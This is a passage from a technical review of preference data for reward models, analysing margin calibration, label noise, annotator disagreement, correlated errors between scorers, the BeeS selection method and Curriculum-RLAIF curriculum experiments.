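This calculation is easy to get wrong with preference data. Shen, Sharma and Qin explain in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) that the probability of the labelled-better answer can't be used as the model's confidence. Whenever that probability is above 50%, the model is correct by definition, so every bin above 50% would have perfect accuracy. To avoid this, they enter each pair twice, once in each order, and check how often the first answer is the one labelled better.

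Evidence on actual reward models is mixed. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that the accuracy of preference models with about 100 million to 10 billion parameters roughly followed the Bradley–Terry curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors of 26.7% for a baseline model on RewardBench, 10.6% for the paper's new kind of reward model, and 5.2% for a version with further training. These figures come from grouping quality scores into bad, normal and good, so they don't directly measure the calibration of margins.

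*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations with users, tests margins against accuracy. It uses half the test data to fit two constants for converting margins into confidence, and reports an average gap of less than 3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Accuracy also rose with the margin, to 87% on the roughly half of pairs with a margin above 0.2. The plain Bradley–Terry formula converts a margin of 0.2 into a probability of only 55%. That formula doesn't apply directly because *WildReward* trains its models to predict ordered ratings, but the result shows why a raw margin needs a conversion fitted to the particular model.

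The implicit rewards in Yang and colleagues' experiments were less informative. The researchers generated new answers with a DPO-trained model and compared its implicit margins with the choices of an external reward model. The two agreed on 54–55% of pairs in sets selected for small margins and on only 61–63% in sets selected for large ones.

### What label noise does to margins

Label noise pulls probabilities towards 50%. If p is the probability that people would really prefer an answer, and a fraction ε of labels are reversed, the probability that the recorded label favours that answer is

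(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With 30% of labels reversed, a true probability of 90% becomes 66%, and the corresponding margin falls from 2.20 to 0.66. A true probability of 99% becomes 69.6%, and its margin falls from 4.60 to 0.83. If the model learns these noisy probabilities exactly, no pair's margin can exceed 0.85. The pairs stay in the right order, but the margins of the easy ones become hard to tell apart.

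Shen and colleagues saw this compression when they reversed 30% of the training labels. The models' probabilities moved towards 50%, but the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. On RewardBench, the calibration error of a model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Noisier labels apparently improved calibration because the original model was overconfident, which gives little reason to think the noisy model is better at measuring difficulty.

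A model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has a calibration error of zero when each pair appears in both orders, but it can't rank any pairs. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) raises the same problem for models that score reasoning steps. It also describes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The uninformative model has a Brier score of 0.25, while a model that is always right and fully confident has a score of 0.

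Label errors leave the order of pairs unchanged only if they are equally likely for every pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that they aren't, because long or confusing answers are harder to label. Suppose people prefer the better answer 90% of the time in a pair of long answers and 70% of the time in a pair of short ones, but labels are flipped 40% of the time for the long pair and 10% of the time for the short pair. The recorded labels would then favour the better answer 58% of the time for the long pair and 66% for the short one. A model that learned these probabilities would rate the long pair as more difficult, although people have a much clearer preference about it.

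Xu and colleagues estimate a separate error rate for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is and the implicit rewards of the model being trained. Using the implicit rewards brings back circularity, because the model's own margins help determine how reliable each label is assumed to be during training.

Calibration is also an average, so it can hide a bias. Suppose a model is 80% confident about each of 1,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in half of them. If it is right about 65% of those and 95% of the others, it is right 80% of the time overall and looks calibrated, even though it is overconfident by 15 percentage points when it picks the longer answer.

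### Pairs on which people disagree

Human confidence differs from agreement between people, because two labellers can each be certain and choose opposite answers. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of the pairs in one dataset and 15% in the other, some annotators significantly preferred the first answer and others the second.

They measured how strongly reward models favoured one answer over the other in different kinds of pair. Two of the models, Nemotron and Skywork, were large external scorers. They trained the others for the study, either on the majority vote for each pair or on every individual vote. The table gives the average results on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair.

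| Reward model | Measure | People agree on a winner | Most people call it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 70B | Score gap | 7.33 | 3.48 |
| Skywork, 27B | Probability of preferred answer | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | Probability of preferred answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | Probability of preferred answer | 0.67 | 0.58 |

All four models favoured one answer less strongly when people saw a tie, which gives some support to the idea behind reward distance. But Skywork still gave its preferred answer a 76% chance in pairs that most annotators called ties. (The measure always takes the answer the model prefers, so random errors alone would push it above 50%.)

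The models usually scored one response clearly higher than the other even when people disagreed about which was better. For example, one model trained to predict helpfulness ratings had an average margin of 1.57 when people agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they called a tie. The average was 1.22 when they disagreed and 1.34 when they disagreed strongly. If margins reflected disagreement, the strongest disagreements should have had some of the smallest margins.

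Majority voting explains part of this. If 70% of people prefer an answer, a majority of five random annotators will choose it 84% of the time. A model that learns to predict the majority vote will therefore have a margin of 1.64, nearly twice the 0.85 that reflects individual opinion. Training on every vote instead lowered the models' confidence in general, but they still failed to separate disputed pairs from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, to represent different people's views. These models raised the chance of ranking a random disputed pair above a random agreed pair by 16 percentage points.

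The share of disagreement that comes from taste probably varies by task. Zhang and colleagues list errors in the answers as a cause in only 14% of the disputed pairs they examined in one dataset and 24% in the other. In OpenAI's summarisation work, the researchers' agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed together. This suggests that many of their disagreements came from missed details, although some may have deferred to their colleagues. A small group judging summaries by shared criteria is also likely to agree more often than members of the public choosing between chatbot answers.

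### What a correlation with human confidence can establish

If a careful replication found a strong correlation on a properly converted scale, it would show that people tend to find summaries harder to compare when an external scorer rates them similarly, but not why. Human confidence and reward distance might both be high because one summary is much longer or breaks off mid-sentence. A simple control would be to check whether reward distance predicts confidence better than the difference in length does.

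A correlation between reward distance and annotator confidence also would not show that the labels are right. An annotator who firmly believes that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 will report high confidence. If the reward model scores the answer with the correct date much higher, the reward distance will also be large. The pair would then strengthen the correlation even though its label is wrong.

Human confidence is also the wrong target if the aim is to find pairs that a particular model can learn from. The slow database query, for example, is easy for an engineer but hard for a small model. An internal scorer could therefore be more useful even if it correlates less well with human confidence.

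A direct comparison would need several human votes on each pair. It would also need scores for the same pairs from an external scorer, a held-out scorer, and the internal scorer both before and after it trained on them. The difference between the internal scorer's two results would show how much training on a pair makes the margin a worse measure of how difficult humans find it. Lin and colleagues tested only the external scorer against human ratings, and Wang and colleagues compared margins with GPT-4 only on pairs their models had not trained on.

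## Comparing reward models with each other: how independent is an external check?

Human votes are expensive, so researchers often check one reward model's margins against another's. If two reward models both rate a pair as easy, the pair probably is easy, unless both models make the same mistakes. Deng and colleagues compared several reward models on the same pairs, then combined their margins to choose training data.

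### Weak and strong correlations

Deng and colleagues gave every pair in UltraFeedback two signed margins. The external margin came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which was then the best reward model of its size on RewardBench. For the implicit margin, they trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with DPO on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs. Those pairs are about 3% of UltraFeedback, so nearly all the pairs the small model scored were held out from its DPO training.

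The two margins were weakly correlated. Pairs with a high implicit margin had a wide range of external margins, some strongly negative, and the reverse was also true. The other datasets showed the same pattern. By contrast, implicit margins from the 1-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 were strongly correlated. The evidence for both findings is scatter plots without correlation coefficients.

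Deng and colleagues conclude that the external and implicit scorers capture different preferences and are worth combining. But a weak correlation between the scorers could also mean that one of them is inaccurate. If two scorers estimate the same true margin with independent errors, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the true margin. Two scorers that each correlate with the true margin at 0.8 would correlate with each other at 0.64. If their correlation with each other were only 0.1, and one correlated with the true margin at 0.8, the other's correlation with it would be only about 0.13.

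A strong correlation between scorers is ambiguous too, because it can come partly from shared errors. Suppose the true margins have a variance of 1 and each scorer adds its own error with a variance of 0.1. The scorers then correlate with each other at 0.91 and with the true margins at 0.95. If they instead share an error with a variance of 1, and each adds its own error with a variance of 0.2, they still correlate with each other at 0.91, but with the true margins at only 0.67.

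The two Llama models could easily share errors, because they come from the same developer and went through the same kind of preference training, probably on the same 2,000 pairs. If the longer answer won unusually often in that sample, both models could have learned to favour length. The correlation justifies using the smaller model in place of the larger one to save compute, as Deng and colleagues do, but it doesn't show that either model is right.

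They also examined pairs from online training, in which the language model writes several answers to each prompt and a reward model picks the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Many of these pairs were ambiguous when scored by a second reward model with a similar RewardBench score, even though they should be some of the clearest pairs available. Selecting pairs by a noisy margin would produce some of this ambiguity even if both models were equally good. The disagreement at least suggests that the second model didn't share all of the first one's errors.

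### How BeeS combines the margins

Deng and colleagues' method, Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection (BeeS), first trains one or more small models on the random seed set. For every pair in the dataset, it then computes an implicit margin from each small model and an external margin from each outside reward model.

Next, BeeS maps the margins onto the 0-to-1 scale described earlier and treats each result as the probability that the label is right. The lower limit is −2, and the upper limit varies by scorer, so that only a few outlying pairs lie above it. For two scorers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the combined probability is

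P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

Finally, BeeS keeps the pairs with the highest combined values.

The formula amounts to multiplying odds. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7. Their product is 27 to 7, a probability of 0.79. Two scores of 0.8 have odds of 4 to 1 each, which multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

Deng and colleagues describe BeeS as strict, because a low margin from any one scorer should push a pair down the ranking. A single 0 does normally force the combined value to 0, but in the middle of the range, a high value from one scorer can outweigh a low value from another. The pair with 0.9 and 0.3 ranks above a pair with 0.6 from both scorers, whose combined value is 0.69.

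The converted values are better read as a ranking than as probabilities. With limits of −2 and 6, a margin of 0 becomes 0.25, although a scorer with no preference should give 0.5. If both scorers give a margin of 0, the combined value is 0.10.

The product formula also requires the scorers to be conditionally independent. Among correctly labelled pairs, one scorer's margin must carry no information about the other's, and the same must hold among wrongly labelled pairs. Suppose two scorers each pick the better answer 80% of the time. The chance that they are right when they agree depends on how often they make the same mistakes:

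| Share of one scorer's mistakes that the other also makes | Chance that both are right when they agree |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.80 |

If the scorers share all their errors, the second adds no information, so two scores of 0.8 should still combine to 0.8. The formula gives 0.94 no matter how many errors they share.

Multiplying the odds also assumes that, before anyone looks at the scores, a label is as likely to be wrong as right. If 75% of the labels in a dataset are correct, each score of 0.8 already reflects that, so multiplying the odds counts it twice. When it is counted only once, two independent scores of 0.8 should combine to 0.84.

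Overconfidence does little harm to a ranking if the two scorers' errors overlap to the same degree on every pair, but adding a third scorer can do more harm. Suppose two sibling models that always make the same mistakes both give a pair 0.7, and an unrelated model gives it 0.3. The siblings' scores should count as one, which the unrelated model's score cancels, so the result should be 0.5. The formula counts the siblings' scores separately and returns 0.7.

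### Results with a tenth of the data

Deng and colleagues trained language models on the 6,000 pairs that BeeS ranked highest, about 10% of the data. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed baseline model. The table shows win rates in percent, corrected for answer length. In the modified version of UltraFeedback, a Llama model wrote the answers and a small reward model labelled them.

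| Llama-3-8B model and dataset | Random tenth | Largest external margins | Largest implicit margins | BeeS | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, UltraFeedback | 12.3 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| Instruct model, UltraFeedback | 22.7 | 26.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| Base model, modified UltraFeedback | 11.6 | 21.1 | 18.9 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
| Instruct model, modified UltraFeedback | 31.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |

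BeeS did best in all four cases, but on the original UltraFeedback it beat the implicit margin alone by only 0.2 and 0.3 points. A win rate of 20% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and each result comes from a single training run.

The comparison with the full dataset is more convincing because BeeS also did better on one Mistral and two Qwen models. Across all seven comparisons, its advantage ranged from 0.2 to 8.0 points with the length correction and from 1.8 to 5.5 points without it, so the paper's summary of 3 to 8 points slightly overstates the advantage. BeeS also helped in online training, where keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs per round raised the length-corrected win rate after three rounds from 29.0% to 32.3% for the base model and from 44.5% to 48.5% for the instruct model.

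Smaller experiments, with 2,000 selected pairs each, suggest why combining the margins is useful. On HH-RLHF, selecting the pairs with the largest external margins gave a win rate of 82%, slightly below the 84% for random pairs, while selecting those with the largest implicit margins gave 92%. On Reddit summaries, the largest implicit margins gave 31%, compared with 47% for random pairs and 66% for the largest external margins. BeeS, which combines the two margins, scored 90% on HH-RLHF and 83% on Reddit summaries. Each scorer apparently failed on one dataset, which supports the idea that the weak correlation partly reflects inaccurate scorers. BeeS is then useful mainly because a researcher with a new dataset may not know which scorer to trust.

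### What independence requires

An external scorer's errors are more likely to be independent of the learner's if the two models differ in their training pairs, base model, source of labels and stylistic biases, not just in name or developer.

Training pairs overlap more than might be expected from the number of public datasets. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) set aside 24,806 pairs from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, another public collection, for a final test of its results. About 89% came from two versions of UltraFeedback. Removing overlapping prompts eliminated 2,245 pairs (9%) and 14% of the distinct prompts. The search ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but would have missed reworded prompts, so the true overlap may be larger.

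The base model matters because a reward model starts out as a language model and keeps some of its biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest. In general, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and ability higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower.

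Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and models built on a third base, Qwen, remained different even then. Most of the tests used one-word answers, so the effect on margins between full answers is unclear. For example, if one answer to a question about moving abroad for a better job stresses opportunity and the other stresses family, two Llama-based scorers might both favour the first. Their agreement would not be independent evidence that it is better.

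By this standard, the 2,000 pairs that Deng and colleagues used to train their implicit scorers are very few. What the 1B and 3B models had in common before preference training may account for much of their agreement. (An implicit reward measures the change from the reference model, though, which should remove some of the shared bias.)

Labels can also carry one model's errors into another. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original training data for the family of reward models that supplied the external margins. In 73% of the 81,973 pairs, Llama 3 or 3.1 models wrote the answers and another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the winner. People labelled 17% of the pairs and GPT-4 labelled 10%. ArmoRM often gave higher scores to answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than to answers from 70-billion-parameter ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspected a bias and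 lowered the smaller model's scores by 0.1 before choosing which pairs to keep, but this could not correct any wrong labels in those pairs.

NVIDIA suggests that a Gemma-based reward model trained on the Skywork data learned GPT-4's preferences from that data. *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, the documentation for NVIDIA's own reward model, reports almost the same overall RewardBench score for NVIDIA's model (94.1) and the Skywork model (93.8). The two were within 2.2 points of each other on three sets of difficult chat pairs where people had decided which answer was better. On three sets where GPT-4 had decided, the Skywork model was 11 to 19 points ahead. NVIDIA has an interest in its explanation, but the difference between the human-labelled and GPT-4-labelled sets is hard to dismiss. This matters for BeeS because GPT-4 labelled some of the external scorer's training pairs and also judged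 the final results.

The GPT-4-labelled pairs in the Skywork data came from OffsetBias, a dataset in which the losing answers look good but contain specific errors, so that a reward model learns not to rely on length or polish. Adding them may have reduced this shared bias while introducing another.

Two reward models can also agree because they favour the same style. According to a DigitalOcean tutorial on the benchmark RewardBench 2, the benchmark's developers found that reward models tend to prefer answers from their own base model, and drew answers from a pool of models to limit the effect. If one answer in a pair comes from Llama and the other from Gemma, a Llama-based learner and a Llama-based external scorer may both favour the Llama answer for its style.

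### Models with no known connection also share errors

Even two models that differ in all these respects may make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, against 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, it was 42% against 13%.

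A shared developer, a shared architecture and higher accuracy all made agreement more likely. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the larger one, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared architecture 8 and higher accuracy about 5. The best available external scorer may therefore make mistakes that resemble those of other strong models.

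Some of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key, because two accurate models would both be marked wrong for choosing the right answer. The measure also doesn't carry over directly to preference pairs, because with only two answers, scorers that are both wrong must have chosen the same one. The useful figure for pairs is how often two scorers are wrong about the same pair.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even stronger correlations in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, although three companies built the models. But forecasting errors correlate partly because some events surprise everyone. Two forecasters who gave every question a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they worked independently.

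Kim and colleagues also used language models to judge other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they made the same mistake. An external scorer can likewise approve a learner's errors if it shares them.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Researchers often choose an external scorer by its rank on *RewardBench* (2024), which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers to prompts about chat, reasoning and safety. Many of the pairs have a checkable difference, such as a bug or a factual error. A high score is evidence that a model is accurate on these prompts, but two high-scoring models can still disagree on other prompts or make the same mistakes.

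The score may also be inflated. Models trained on the first version of the Skywork data had topped RewardBench, but that data accidentally overlapped with the benchmark. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, a researcher's blog post, traces the overlap to one of the Magpie datasets, the source of the ArmoRM-labelled pairs. The developers then released version 0.2. The external scorer in the BeeS experiments has the same version number, so this particular overlap probably didn't affect its ranking.

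Reward models can rank differently from one benchmark to another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares popular preference datasets by the benchmark scores of reward models trained on them. The models trained on two of the datasets both scored 84.2 on RewardBench, but they scored 66.7 and 49.0 on RewardBench 2. The model trained on another dataset, Infinity-Preference, scored higher on RewardBench than the one trained on 100,000 human votes from the Arena website (88.1 against 74.5), but lower on a benchmark of human preferences (62.8 against 69.4).

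*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adds that the best models exceed 95% on RewardBench, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Unsurprisingly, then, one highly ranked reward model can give a pair a large score margin while another gives it a small one.

### The external scorer in Curriculum-RLAIF

The same conditions apply to the experiment that compared internal and external scoring. Lin and colleagues used LLaMA-3.3-70B to label the training pairs and TextEval-Llama3.1-70B as the external scorer. One of the three models they trained was LLaMA-3-8B, so in that case all three models came from the Llama 3 family. The other two trained models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, provide a better test, although their reward models also learned from Llama's labels.

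TextEval's training data is also unknown, as NVIDIA's comparison of reward models lists it as "Not disclosed". TextEval is very unlikely to have trained on the pairs in the main experiment, because Lin and colleagues generated new answers for that experiment. But it could have trained on the public summarisation data they used to compare reward distance with human confidence. If it did, some of the correlation they found could come from that training, which would make TextEval's margins look more reliable than they are on new pairs.

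It is also unclear how TextEval produces a score. Lin and colleagues define reward distance from a separate score for each answer, but don't explain where the scores come from. They took TextEval from RewardBench's category for generative reward models, which judge answers by writing text, and some of these models don't score answers separately. Skywork AI, for example, describes its Critic models as judges that compare two answers. If TextEval wrote ratings from 1 to 10, many pairs would have the same distance, and the division into four equal curriculum stages would depend partly on how the researchers broke ties. Scores computed from the probabilities of TextEval's possible replies would allow a finer ranking.

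Stylistic bias is less of a concern here because both answers in each pair came from the same base model. A general preference for Llama's style would raise both scores and mostly cancel in the reward distance, but a bias towards length or confident wording would remain. GPT-4o, which judged the final results, is from outside the Llama family but may share some of these biases.

Shared errors would probably make the external scorer's curriculum more like the internal one, which would shrink the difference between their results. The slight advantage of internal scoring therefore shows little about how an independent scorer would have performed. To find out, researchers could add an external scorer that uses a different base model and whose training labels all come from people. They could also measure how often this scorer and the learner misjudge the same pairs, using a set where several people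 agree on the better answer.

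## Training experiments that change which model scores difficulty

A scorer may match human judgement poorly and still put training pairs in a useful order, so the direct way to compare scorers is to train models on the orders they produce. In *Curriculum-RLAIF* (first posted in May 2025; published in Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026), Lin and colleagues kept the preference pairs fixed, changed the model that rated their difficulty, and measured how good the final language model was.

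In each run, the researchers first trained a reward model on the pairs in four stages, from easy to difficult. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The win rate is the share of 1,000 samples on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's. The experiments covered three tasks (harmless replies to provocative prompts, helpful replies, and summaries of Reddit posts) and three base models (Gemma-1-2B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B). The published win rates are averages over five runs.

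Each stage uses a quarter of the data, made up of the unused pairs with the largest reward distance. The external scorer, TextEval-Llama3.1-70B, rates every pair once. The internal scorer is the reward model being trained, which rates the remaining pairs again before the next stage. A third scorer uses the implicit rewards of a language model trained with DPO. Lin and colleagues don't say which pairs it was trained on, so it is unclear whether it rated pairs from its own training data.

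### Results on randomly sampled pairs

One version of the experiment used only random pairs. To make each pair, the base model answers the same prompt twice, and LLaMA-3.3-70B labels the better answer. Ordinary RLAIF trains on such pairs without sorting them. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Base model and task | Ordinary RLAIF | Internal scorer | External scorer | Implicit scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
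| Gemma 2B, harmlessness | 83 | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| Gemma 2B, helpfulness | 86 | 88 | 87 | 85 |
| Gemma 2B, summarisation | 80 | 85 | 86 | 82 |
| LLaMA 8B, harmlessness | 88 | 89 | 85 | 90 |
| LLaMA 8B, helpfulness | 90 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| LLaMA 8B, summarisation | 85 | 90 | 89 | 87 |
| Qwen 32B, harmlessness | 91 | 93 | 90 | 94 |
| Qwen 32B, helpfulness | 93 | 94 | 91 | 93 |
| Qwen 32B, summarisation | 90 | 92 | 93 | 91 |

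The internal scorer beat the external one in seven of the nine comparisons, by 1 to 4 points, and lost the other two by 1 point. Both losses were in summarisation, the only task on which Lin and colleagues had checked the external scorer against human confidence.

Four comparisons, harmlessness and helpfulness with each of the two larger models, account for 14 of the 16 points in the internal scorer's total lead. Its lead in the other five averages only 0.4 points. Those four are also the only comparisons where the external curriculum did worse than ordinary RLAIF, by 1 to 3 points, while the internal curriculum did only 1 or 2 points better. The lead therefore comes more from the external order hurting performance than from the internal order improving it.

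Lin and colleagues report spreads of 1 to 3 points for these two scorers but don't say whether the spreads are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard deviations over five runs, the four large leads are 2.1 to 3.2 times their standard errors, and the other five differences are less than 1.3 times theirs. If they are standard errors, none of the nine differences reaches 1.5 times its standard error.

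The number of wins is also inconclusive. If each comparison were a coin flip, a given side would win seven or more of nine about 9% of the time. The comparisons are not independent either, because they share a judge, an external scorer and a labelling model.

Every win rate is against the base model, and most are close to 90%, which leaves little room for differences between the trained models. Having GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with each other would be more sensitive, since two models that each beat the base model 90% of the time could still differ clearly in that comparison. The experiment does avoid the circularity of using one model both to select data and to grade answers, because GPT-4o did not choose the order of the data.

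The implicit scorer did worse than the internal one in seven of nine comparisons and beat the external one in four. Qi and colleagues argue that implicit rewards should have an advantage because they stay aligned with the language model throughout training, while a separate reward model does worse when the data changes. That argument fits DPO, in which the language model learns from the pairs. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a separate reward model learns from the pairs, so the implicit scorer is not the model being trained and loses much of that advantage.

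### Building difficulty into the pairs

Lin and colleagues' own method doesn't score difficulty at all. It controls how the answers are written, using prompts that steer the base model towards a good or a bad answer. Suppose a user complains that a neighbour plays loud music all night. With a prompt for a harmless reply, the model might sympathise. With a prompt for a harmful one, it might swear about the neighbour. With no steering, it might suggest asking the neighbour to turn the music down. The four stages use these answers as follows:

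1. A good-prompted answer against a bad-prompted one.
2. An unprompted answer against a bad-prompted one.
3. A good-prompted answer against an unprompted one.
4. Two unprompted answers, which are the random pairs described above.

In the first three stages the label comes from the prompts, so LLaMA-3.3-70B only has to label the last quarter of the data. The labels from the prompts are sometimes wrong. When GPT-4o checked the pairs in the second and third stages, it preferred the supposedly worse answer in 11–15% of cases with Gemma, 4–9% with LLaMA and 1–3% with Qwen. For every model and task, the error rate was slightly higher in the third stage than in the second, which supports putting the second stage before the third.

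Lin and colleagues also gave this mixed data to the three scorers and let them sort it:

| Base model and task | Internal scorer | External scorer | Implicit scorer | Order set by prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness | 93 | 91 | 90 | 92 |
| Gemma 2B, helpfulness | 91 | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Gemma 2B, summarisation | 88 | 89 | 87 | 88 |
| LLaMA 8B, harmlessness | 91 | 88 | 92 | 93 |
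| LLaMA 8B, helpfulness | 93 | 91 | 91 | 95 |
| LLaMA 8B, summarisation | 95 | 91 | 89 | 92 |
| Qwen 32B, harmlessness | 94 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Qwen 32B, helpfulness | 96 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| Qwen 32B, summarisation | 94 | 93 | 93 | 95 |

The internal scorer beat the external one in eight of nine comparisons, again by 1 to 4 points. Its average lead was 1.8 points on both kinds of data. But the order set by the prompts beat the internal scorer's order in six comparisons, tied it in one and lost to it in two, with an average lead of 0.7 points. A useful curriculum evidently doesn't require a model to score the pairs.

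The published paper's main table makes Lin and colleagues' method look stronger than this. It compares the method, trained on mixed data, with the scorers' results on random pairs, and the method leads the internal scorer by 2 to 5 points in every comparison. Most of that lead comes from the difference in data. In the paper's first version, the main table used mixed data for all the curricula, and the internal scorer and the prompt-built method each won three of six comparisons.

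The first version included no 32-billion-parameter model and reported no spreads. Its 12 win rates for the internal and external scorers reappear unchanged in the published results on mixed data, where they are described as averages over five runs. The win rates in the first version may also have been averages over several runs, without being labeled as such. If they were not, the published spreads are hard to interpret.

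### How much the order matters

The two versions also differ on the order of the pairs. The first version says that each new stage takes the remaining pairs with the smallest reward distance, and that the external scorer's stages have increasing distances. Taken literally, that puts the difficult pairs first. The published version says that each stage takes the remaining pairs with the largest reward distance.

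The wording in the first version is probably a mistake. That version's plot of the internal scorer's stages shows distances falling from near the top of the scale to near zero. There is no such plot for the external scorer, but its win rates on mixed data are well above those of a curriculum that Lin and colleagues deliberately reversed.

One test reversed the prompt-built curriculum, so training began with the random pairs and ended with the most contrasting ones. Another shuffled the stages. The table compares the resulting differences with the effects of other changes in the experiment, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task.

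| Change | Average gain, points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Internal scorer instead of external, random pairs | 1.8 | −1 to 4 |
| Internal scorer instead of external, mixed data | 1.8 | −1 to 4 |
| Mixed data instead of random pairs, internal scorer | 2.6 | 1 to 5 |
| Ordinary RLAIF's labelling instead of that of Constitutional AI | 3.9 | 1 to 6 |
| Prompt-built order instead of shuffled stages | 6.9 | 6 to 8 |
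| Prompt-built order instead of reversed stages | 10.3 | 6 to 13 |

In this experiment, the order of the pairs mattered several times as much as the choice between the internal and external scorers. Lin and colleagues also tried moving from easy to difficult pairs by gradually replacing contrasting pairs with random ones, without the two intermediate stages. Win rates were 4 to 7 points lower than with those stages.

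However, difficulty may not explain all of the effect, because reversing the stages also changes which kind of answer the reward model is trained on last. The prompt-built curriculum ends with unprompted answers, which resemble those the reward model will score during reinforcement learning, while the reversed curriculum ends with answers written to be good or bad on purpose. If a reward model is influenced most by its latest training data, the reversed curriculum would do badly even if difficulty were irrelevant.

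The random pairs allow a cleaner test because all the answers come from the same process. Sorting those pairs raised the win rate over ordinary RLAIF by an average of 2.9 points with the internal scorer and 1.1 points with the external scorer. The internal scorer's gain was at least 1 point in every case. These gains are more likely to reflect difficulty, and they are much smaller than the gap between the prompt-built curriculum and its reversal.

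External sorting lowered win rates on some random pairs but beat the shuffled stages in all nine comparisons on mixed data. This is not surprising, because the mixed data includes large differences in quality that any competent scorer should detect. Two unprompted answers from one model are usually closer in quality, so scoring errors affect the ranking more. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the scores correlate with the true values at 0.89 when the true values have a standard deviation of 2, but at only 0.45 when that standard deviation is 0.5.

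### What the internal scorer had already seen

The internal scorer in this experiment selects pairs for each stage only from those not yet used in training, which avoids the distortion caused by training on a pair before rating it.

The costs that Lin and colleagues report are consistent with this. They count 9/4 N scored pairs for the internal scorer, where N is the size of the dataset. That is what one would expect if the reward model scores all the pairs before the first stage, the remaining three quarters before the second, and the remaining half before the third:

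1 + 3/4 + 1/2 = 9/4

The last quarter needs no scoring because every pair in it goes into the final stage.

When the internal scorer rates a pair, it has trained on the earlier stages but not on that pair, just like a held-out scorer trained on those stages. The experiment therefore does not test whether a model can rate pairs it has trained on. The remaining circularity comes from the scorer's errors.

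The design limits the harm from those errors too. Suppose the first stage teaches the reward model to favour long answers. Pairs whose answers differ greatly in length will then have large reward distances, and many of them will enter the second stage. In some of these pairs, the shorter answer is labelled as better. Reward distance ignores the label, so these pairs also enter early. They can correct the bias, because the model's confident mistakes produce the largest updates. Self-paced learning, which selects pairs with a low loss first, would leave them until last.

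This protection fails if the labels share the reward model's bias. If LLaMA-3.3-70B also favours long answers, few pairs will contradict the reward model, and training will strengthen that preference. As in self-paced learning, though, the curriculum eventually uses every pair, so a bad difficulty rating affects only the order in which the model trains on the pairs.

### Scores before the first stage

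An internal scorer has a problem at the start of training, when it has not yet learned any preferences. Lin and colleagues don't explain how they scored the data for the first stage. The scoring total of 9/4 N suggests that they didn't choose that stage's data at random, since scoring would then begin with three quarters of the data and the total would be 5/4 N.

If the reward model's final layer starts with random weights, its first ratings measure something other than quality. In the linear model from the theory section, the signed margin is w · d, where d is the difference between the two answers' representations. If the weights in w are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation s, the expected reward distance is

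E|w · d| = s ‖d‖ √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 s ‖d‖

An untrained scorer tends to give large distances to pairs whose answers have very different representations. It would probably place a short refusal far from a long list of instructions, and it might do the same with two equally good answers in different formats. Any one set of random weights is also more sensitive to some differences than to others. Ranking the mixed data by these distances might still favour the contrasting pairs, but with random pairs the first stage could be close to a random quarter of the data.

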